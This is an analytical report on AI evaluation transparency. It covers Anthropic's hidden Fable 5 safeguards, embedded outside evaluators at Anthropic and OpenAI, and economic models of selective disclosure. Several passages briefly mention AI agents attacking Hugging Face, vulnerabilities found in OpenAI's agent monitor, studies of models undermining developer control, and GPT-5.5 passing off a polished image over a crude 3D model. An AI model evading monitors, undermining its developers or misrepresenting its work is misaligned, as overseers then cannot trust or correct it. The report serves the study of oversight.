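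In a confidential review, the developer shows everything to independent experts, who agree to keep the details secret and publish their verdict. They can examine things the other methods can't reveal, such as how much the researchers helped the model, how many attempts failed, and how serious the weakness is in practice. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI already have comparable access for other purposes. The public learns only what the reviewers are free to say, and has to rely on their competence and independence instead of on mathematics. Each additional reviewer also makes the whole finding more likely to leak.

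The NSA's assessment is a kind of confidential review, but the agency also intercepts foreign communications, so it has its own reasons for secrecy. Briefing outside cryptographers, as Soghoian proposed, would give the public a second opinion. A public challenge or a zero-knowledge proof would probably reveal too much while the internet still depends on the affected algorithms. A hash would have been easy and safe to publish, but the companies did not include one in their joint statement.

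## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A confidential review, such as the NSA's assessment of the cryptographic findings, works only if the reviewers can see what the developer withholds from everyone else. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators this kind of access to their models and training. Evaluators had already had problems even with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use.

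### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards, and only a few vetted partners could use Mythos. The safeguards are classifiers, programs that detect particular topics, in this case cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train another model on Claude's answers, and work on building frontier language models.

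When a question triggered the cybersecurity or biology classifier, a less powerful model answered it and the user saw a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguard on building language models at first let Fable answer, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user could not see. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how researchers evaluate AI, said that month that evaluators could not tell whether Fable had failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a safeguard had blocked a proper answer.

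Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, averaged over everything people use Fable for. But it could have affected a large share of the answers on a benchmark about building AI systems, because such a benchmark tests the kind of work that the restriction targeted.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable might speed up other developers, who would then build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already barred people from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms alone would not stop those most willing to break them. This is a stronger reason to restrict the model than to hide the restriction, since Anthropic was already restricting biology openly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry, in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert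 called the plan "appalling".

Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days. According to the system card's June 11 changelog, flagged requests about building language models would now go to a Claude Opus model, as flagged requests on other topics already did. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees which model answered.

The visible safeguards still complicated testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, explains that most evaluators used Fable through the API, the interface for programmers, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to Opus automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

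Suppose an evaluator sets Fable 200 tasks and the classifiers flag 30 of them. (These numbers are invented.) Fable solves 136 of the other 170, and Opus solves 18 of the flagged ones. Fable's score is 68% if refusals count as failures, 77% if Opus's answers count, and 80% if the evaluator leaves out the flagged tasks. The first two figures describe what a customer gets, depending on the settings. The third is closest to what the model can do, although the flagged tasks may have been harder. Under the hidden safeguard, an evaluator could not have calculated the third figure, because nobody outside Anthropic would have known which 30 tasks to leave out.

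Anthropic can test the model with the safeguards off, and all the Mythos 5 scores in its system card come from such tests. An outsider with an ordinary account can't repeat those tests.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders need to see more than a finished model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external testers often received a model shortly before its release, when the company might already have been using it internally for a long time. Testers who have only the model also can't examine how the company monitors it. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught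 it.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove sensitive details.

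METR had already begun its first large assessment in August. It took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic had some control over the questions. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

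Anthropic has a different financial arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

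METR published two documents on November 5. One estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers part of a report that Anthropic issued in August. METR could read both the private and public versions of that report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an important difference between the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone with only the public version could not have known how close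 the estimate was to 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the detail about their work.

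| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training, test and monitoring records |
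| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |

OpenAI and the assessors agree on a subject, and the assessors have some freedom within it. METR, for example, sets its own priorities for studying the training run. Goodfire is only partly an outside check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

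Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its six weeks at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

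OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and delays before publication. Apollo says that OpenAI may remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report.

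Several safety researchers told NPR that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

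The new assessments have produced little to judge so far. Transluce's six-week assessment begins in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for a team of six. On December 5, METR's home page listed an earlier test of OpenAI's internal monitoring but nothing from the new study. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the earlier test, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

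### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and discusses how to make the results of such access useful. Under Transluce's terms, for example, its staff will study at least one model that nobody outside OpenAI can use, and the public will learn nothing about that model from them. Access can also fail to produce evidence if the evaluators run poor tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

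Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' statements about the risk of humanity losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is too early to talk of auditing them. Cotra argues that investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

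Cotra expects publishing evidence to have several benefits. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate over safety standards, and they have less to gain from faster AI development than company employees do. Readers could also use the published evidence to tell which evaluators are rigorous and which are merely friendly to the company. This last benefit applies equally to claims about a model's strength.

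Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible. METR explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face attack but did not release its prompts or code.

Anthropic defends confidential review by arguing that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Without confidential review, often nobody outside the company would see this information. Anthropic's August report supports this argument, because METR could hardly have questioned the public wording so precisely without seeing the private version.

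But "commercially sensitive" is a broad category. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. Withholding a faster training method might slow a dangerous race, and it would certainly protect Anthropic's lead. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. Safety is a much weaker reason to withhold methods of monitoring AI agents, which Cotra wants competitors to copy.

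### What a reader can conclude when the evidence is missing

METR's November assessment is a good test of how far readers can rely on an evaluator's summary alone. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

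METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that part of the evidence for this is public. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

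That interval accounts only for chance. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The published figures alone suggest that some acceleration is likely, but they do not establish that the rate has doubled.

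Readers who accept "about twice" have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR is well placed to interpret it and has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate or play down the result, but it writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Another competent evaluator might have estimated 1.5 times from the same material. Because the evidence is not public, a second group cannot use it to make its own estimate, so "about twice" remains the informed opinion of one team.

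METR also disclosed facts that help readers judge how far to trust that team. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions but criticised them anyway, which counts slightly in its favour.

The evidence is thinner for METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Tadepalli argues, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the gain then comes from the extra computing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

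rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and Anthropic doubles the computing power to match, the rate of progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied the rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so it accounts for about 46% of the increase.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used to try out ideas. Readers can follow the disagreement but can't settle it without Anthropic's internal figures, which would show whether that computing power had grown in step with AI's contribution. The two estimates also partly reflect different definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it worthwhile, someone could credit AI with it.

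Readers do not always have to rely so heavily on an evaluator that has confidential access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers could see most of the evidence for those conclusions and use it to dispute them.

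## What was withheld in each case, and why developers publish selectively

The table compares seven strength claims from the earlier sections. The "withheld" column lists what outsiders would have needed to check each claim fully.

| Claim | Released | Withheld | Reason given | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero beat Stockfish, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6 (DeepMind, 2018) | The method and 110 of the games | The engine, its weights and the other 890 games | A team member cited Google's internal systems and the journal's limited scope | Volunteers, by rebuilding the system | The method works, but only DeepMind's record supports the match score |
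| AlphaChip's layouts matched or beat those of human engineers (Google, 2021) | Most of the code and, later, trained weights | The TPU blocks behind the main results | The designs are confidential | San Diego researchers, on public circuits | It usually lost to rival methods there; no outsider has tested it on the original blocks |
| o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath (OpenAI, 2024) | The score | The tested version, computing budget, number of attempts and scaffold | None known | Epoch AI, on the version released later | About 10% |
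| Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena rating of 1417 (Meta, 2025) | A different version of Maverick | The tested version and the scores of other private variants | None known | The Arena, on the released version | 32nd place, against second for the tested version |
| An AI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI, 2026) | The whole proof, in a form that computers can check | The model, the prompts and the agents' messages | None known | Anyone with a proof checker, and mathematicians | The proof is correct, but only OpenAI's account shows how much the model did |
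| Researchers testing AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) | A joint statement | The algorithms and methods | Attackers could use them | US and British agencies | The discovery is real, but no agency has confirmed how much AI contributed |
| AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but not yet twofold (Anthropic, 2026) | A public risk report | The central estimate, just below 2, and much of the evidence | Some details could help rivals or malicious actors | METR, with confidential access | METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

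Outsiders have fully confirmed only the Navier–Stokes theorem. AlphaZero still won under fairer conditions, but its lead fell by about half. The scores for o3 and Maverick may well be accurate for the versions tested, but they did not hold for the versions people could use. AlphaChip's advantage over human engineers and the size of Anthropic's speed-up are still unsettled.

How much a developer releases is a poor guide to whether outsiders can check its claim. Google released most of AlphaChip's code and later its weights, but the dispute over AlphaChip continues because the original test blocks are private. OpenAI withheld its model, its prompts and millions of messages, but outsiders can check the theorem without them.

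### What each motive explains

Developers seldom explain why they withhold something, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what was kept back.

Publicity can be worth a lot of money. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Tanksley and Wunsch report that South Korea increased its AI spending by $860 million as a result, and that Google's market value rose by more than $350 billion over the next three years. They accept that the match explains only part of Google's rise. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

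Developers announce results to get publicity. They have little reason to help people check those results, because the publicity comes before the checks. Epoch AI published its test of o3 four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the San Diego team published its first AlphaChip study two years after Google's paper.

Developers withhold some details to protect trade secrets, such as a TPU layout or a faster way to train a model. Tanksley and Wunsch think DeepMind was justified in keeping key details of AlphaZero private, given the value of its research. But trade secrecy is a weak explanation for the 890 chess games DeepMind withheld, because they would have taught a competitor very little, and DeepMind published the training method, which a competitor could use. It is also a weak explanation for the missing details about o3's FrontierMath run, since ARC Prize published how many samples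 and tokens the same preview model used on ARC Prize's test.

The work needed to prepare a release better explains why DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero's engine, which Matthew Lai said was closely tied to Google's internal systems. Facebook released ELF OpenGo's code and weights, along with 20 million games, so a large company can do this work if it wants to. The work involved can't explain the unpublished chess games, because the moves of 1,000 games fit in a small text file.

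Contamination is a good reason to keep test questions private. Esposito and Zhang express the usefulness of a question for comparing the best models as

usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show which models are better. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become through leaks or training on similar questions. At z = 1 the question is useless. This is a reason to hide questions, but not to hide test conditions. For example, OpenAI could have stated how many attempts o3 made at each problem without raising z.

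The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for silence in the December cryptography case. That reason is more believable because Anthropic had earlier published its attack on HAWK, which nobody had put into use, and its papers on lattice cryptography, which did not break the standards. A company that used security as a general excuse for secrecy would probably have published less. Concern about misuse can also prevent outsiders from re-running tests. Axios reports that OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, so people with ordinary access could not have measured them.

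### Why a developer might understate a model's strength

A developer that wants customers and investors usually wants its model to look strong, but it may want the same model to look weaker if a high score would trigger safeguards or regulation. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, must add costly safeguards to any model that scores 65% or more. Heron scored 60% with one try per question and 72% with four. The developer could publish 72% in its advertisements and 60% in its safety report, and both figures would be accurate.

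Safeguards reduce customers' goodwill toward developers. Anthropic's users complained that its models refused legitimate requests too often, and Axios reports that the safeguards in the September update intervened 85% less often on medical and biology questions.

There is less evidence that developers understate results. The best example in the table is Anthropic's public statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research, when its private central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. The statement was consistent with the estimate, so Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone. In September, by contrast, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement led to restrictions on the model, but warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its strength.

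Competition is another reason to keep quiet about a success. Smith explains in the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm gains from announcing good news that discourages its competitors, such as a lead they can't easily close. But the firm may lose by announcing news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they could also make. A mathematical breakthrough can encourage competitors by showing that a problem is within reach. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour of such a breakthrough.

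### Selection without an intent to mislead

Selective reporting can mislead readers even if everyone is honest. A team might test ten versions of a model, release the one that scores highest, and report only its score because the other nine seem too dull to publish. Each step is sensible, but the reported score will on average be too high, as the calculation for Chatbot Arena showed.

A developer deliberately misrepresents its system when it makes a statement that it knows is false, or a true one that it knows readers will take to mean something false. Nobody has shown that a developer invented any of the results in the table. Meta came closest to deliberate misrepresentation with Llama 4, because it knew that the version it invited readers to download was not the one with the high rating, though it did call the rated version experimental. Yann LeCun's later remark that the results were "fudged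 a little bit" suggests that some people at Meta knew the presentation was misleading, but it doesn't show who decided on it or what they expected readers to believe.

Readers can often correct for selection without knowing the developer's motive. If a developer reports the best of several variants, the correction is the same whether the developer was careless or trying to mislead, but readers need to know how many variants there were.

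### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have a theory of when sellers reveal what they know. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty if the seller says nothing.

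In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters to the purchase.

Suppose the quality of AI developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers value each model without published results at the average quality of all such models. If no one publishes, that average is 50, so every developer with a model above 50 gains by publishing its results. The average among the rest is then 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a model of quality 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

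Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly. Smith presents a model that Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) developed, in which every disclosure has the same cost *c*. Let *T* be the quality at which a developer gains equally from publishing and staying silent. Then

T − c = average quality of the models below T

With quality spread evenly from 0, the average below *T* is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs 10, the threshold is 20. A developer with a model of quality 20 gets 10 either way, because publishing brings 20 − 10 and the silent models have an average quality of 10. A developer at quality 15 would get only 5 by publishing, so it stays silent, while one at quality 30 would get 20, so it publishes. Only developers below 20 stay silent, and customers are right to think poorly of them. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody gains by publishing, since even the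 best developer would get no more than the overall average.

### When the audience can't tell whether a result exists

Unravelling can stop for reasons other than a cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but wouldn't affect its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news, because a manager with no news can't prove it. Milgrom had noticed this gap in 1981 and suggested a model in which the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has, but he didn't develop it.

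Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that disclosure is free, but a share *p* of developers have no test result. The silent group now contains those developers, whose average quality is 50, and the ones hiding a result below *T*. In Smith's version of the model, *T* equals the average quality of the whole silent group:

T = ( 50p + (1 − p) × T/100 × T/2 ) / ( p + (1 − p) × T/100 )

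The solution is T = 100√p / (1 + √p). The table shows what this means for different values of *p*.

| Developers with no result | Others hide results below | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |

Even a small chance that a developer has no result lets many developers withhold bad results. When half of developers have no result, 41% of those that have one can withhold it, and most of the developers that stay silent have no result to report.

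An AI developer may have hundreds of results, and outsiders rarely know how many. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model of this more general problem, in which a sender has a set of good and bad signals and may show any part of it. In such models, unravelling, where the audience assumes the worst about withheld evidence and the sender therefore reveals everything, fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence there is and the sender can't prove that it has shown it all.

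### How well the models fit AI developers

Dye's explanation fits Llama 4 well. Readers of Meta's announcement did not know that 27 private variants existed, so they had no reason to count the missing scores against Meta. The explanation also fits failed training runs and tests of internal models. It is less convincing for a famous public benchmark, because a large developer has almost certainly run it. In that case *p* is close to zero, so readers should treat a missing score as a bad sign.

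Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Leaks and outside evaluators should therefore encourage disclosure even if they reveal only that a test took place. Transluce's plan to publish what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused would give readers this kind of information.

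The cost model suits results that everyone knows exist, such as Google's results on its TPU blocks, where revealing the designs would be expensive. AlphaZero's missing games fit neither model. Everyone knew that DeepMind had 1,000 games, and publishing them would have cost almost nothing, so a sceptical reader should have assumed that the other 890 contained something embarrassing. But DeepMind had already published the totals, and most readers believed them, so it had little to gain by releasing the rest.

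Readers may be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment where some participants held private information and others had to guess it. The informed participants mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they predicted fairly accurately how the guessers would react. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who follow AI announcements get little such feedback, because many claims are never checked or are checked only after people have stopped paying attention.

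Milgrom analysed what happens when a suspicious buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's results. The salesman reports the best few, so the buyer should assume that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a reader who sees a model beat its rivals on eight benchmarks should expect it to have done less well on the ones left out. How much this should lower the reader's opinion of the model depends on how many were left out.

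Grossman's argument also requires that buyers can eventually verify what the seller tells them. Grossman excludes claims such as a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because "best" is too vague to check. "Our most capable model" has the same problem. Buyers also can't verify a precise score if the developer never releases the version that earned it. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is too hard to describe or verify. Buyers assume that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has poor goods, and they refuse to buy, so sellers of every quality offer a full one. Arena's 2026 rules work a little like a warranty, because a developer loses its place on the leaderboard if the released version differs from the tested one.

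In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) assume that each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders can't see. If the cost is the same for every firm, their model reduces to the one with a threshold of 20. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, it reduces to Dye's, since having no result is like facing an infinite cost. They also show that if disastrous results are common enough, silence looks so bad that firms may disclose everything despite a moderate cost.

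Their theory also explains why some firms publish bad news, which the older models largely rule out. Disclosure does some firms little harm and may even benefit them. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in a sample of companies' earnings forecasts. AI developers also publish bad news. DeepMind's first paper reported 24 losses by AlphaZero in its games from set openings, and OpenAI's chart included o3's lower score. Differences in the harm from disclosure also fit the December cryptography statement, where the details may be secret because the result is strong.

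All these models assume that the sender wants the audience to think highly of it. A developer near a safety threshold may instead want regulators to think its system is weaker than it is, and would then publish the low scores and withhold the high ones. A reader who treats every missing result as a bad one would then underestimate the system.

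## What adequate disclosure would contain

Developers have no common rule for which results to publish, so readers have to guess what a missing result means. A workable rule would require more disclosure for some claims than for others. Every claim should be *interpretable*, meaning readers can tell what the number measures. Some claims should also be *inspectable*, so that specialists can check the test record for mistakes. The most important ones should be *repeatable*, so that outsiders can rerun the test.

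| | Interpretable | Inspectable | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Version, test conditions, number of attempts, standard error and funding | All games, transcripts or outputs, or a random sample of them | Code and weights, or access to a version that doesn't change |
| Who needs it | Anyone who reads the claim | Researchers, journalists and competitors | Evaluators, regulators and large customers |
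| Main cost | A few sentences | Removing private data, and using up secret test questions | Computing, engineers' time, trade secrets and possible misuse |
| Substitute if release is dangerous | A confidential reviewer vouches for the missing facts | A reviewer reads the whole record and reports on it | Tests inside the company, or a cryptographic demonstration |

### Enough to interpret the claim

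One paragraph is usually enough to make a claim interpretable. For Heron, the invented model from the first section, it might read like this:

> Heron 1.2, on sale since March 3, answered 240 of 400 questions correctly (60%, standard error 2.4 percentage points). It tried each question once, without tools, and could write up to 20,000 tokens per answer. A program accepted only answers that matched the key exactly. The company tested four versions and released the one that scored highest. It ran the test itself, did not fund the benchmark and had not seen the questions.

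A marketing department would most want to omit the sentence about the four versions. If the versions were equally good, choosing the highest-scoring one could have raised the score by up to about 2.5 points through luck. Private variants had the same effect on Chatbot Arena.

Evaluators should also disclose the terms they worked under. METR (2026) begins its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 with a note on independence. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. METR also explains that the snapshot it tested is the one labeled "Model 3 Early" in its longer assessment of Anthropic. Without that remark, outsiders could not have connected the results in the two documents.

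Even a well-described number is hard to compare with a competitor's if the two companies use different units. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported on December 8 that the two companies had begun releasing data on how fast their models are improving. They disagree about which unit to use and how fast is too fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a common measure on November 22, according to InfoQ's Chinese-language report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

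Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity depends on the test text and how the model divides it into tokens, so a common standard would have to fix both and use text that no developer had trained on. No formula converts a fall in perplexity into a gain on a benchmark or an Elo lead. Outsiders could compare the two companies' progress only if both reported at least one measure in common.

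### Enough to inspect it

Developers who claim to have beaten a rival or set a record should also let readers inspect the outputs behind the claim, because some faults are visible only there. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture project that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was a crude, untextured shape. A grader could discover this only by opening the model file.

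Where the files are small, as with chess games, the developer should publish all of them. For long transcripts or secret test questions, a random sample can be enough if it is large. If a share *f* of the outputs has some fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains no example of it is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a model cheated on 5% of its tasks, a random sample of five transcripts would miss the cheating 77% of the time, while a sample of 59 would miss it less than 5% of the time. To be equally sure of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, a reader would need a sample of 299.

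Someone other than the developer has to pick the sample. The developer could publish a numbered list of results with a hash of each transcript, so that any later change to a transcript could be detected, and an outsider could then choose numbers from the list at random. DeepMind could have done this with AlphaZero's 1,000 games against Stockfish. If the published totals were right, a random hundred games would have included about 16 decisive games and 84 draws. A very different mixture would have cast doubt on those totals.

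### Enough to repeat it

Few claims need to be repeatable on the day they are announced, but repeatability matters when other people will build on the method, spend heavily because of the result or rely on it for safety. AlphaChip's results met at least the first two conditions.

Repeating a test can be expensive for outsiders as well as developers. *GardenBench* cites an academic project that spent $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, and a test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that cost $26,000 at its most efficient setting. It also cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

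The developer of a hosted model should also keep the tested version available under a fixed name, because an outsider can learn little from a failed re-run if the model has changed since the announcement. *GardenBench* ran its test daily in the second half of August 2026, and the three best models often changed places. In an earlier trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, around the time that OpenAI reported changing it.

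Code is the easiest part for developers to release, but it is often not enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research with some independence. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but for only 38% had they released the seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) or the step-by-step records needed to reproduce a particular run. The sample is small and covers mainly AI research, but it suggests that outsiders often can't fully check a system's results even when its code is public.

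### When release would be dangerous

Publishing some tests in full would help attackers. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, faced this problem with a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes what was published and what was held back.

MLCommons published the types of attack, the scoring method and the number of harmful requests (264, or 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm). It also reported that eight models gave unsafe answers to an average of 11.1% of the plain requests and 18.7% of the disguised ones. It withheld the exact attack prompts, the reusable templates, the code and the detailed settings, but it keeps all the evidence and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers review it under controlled conditions.

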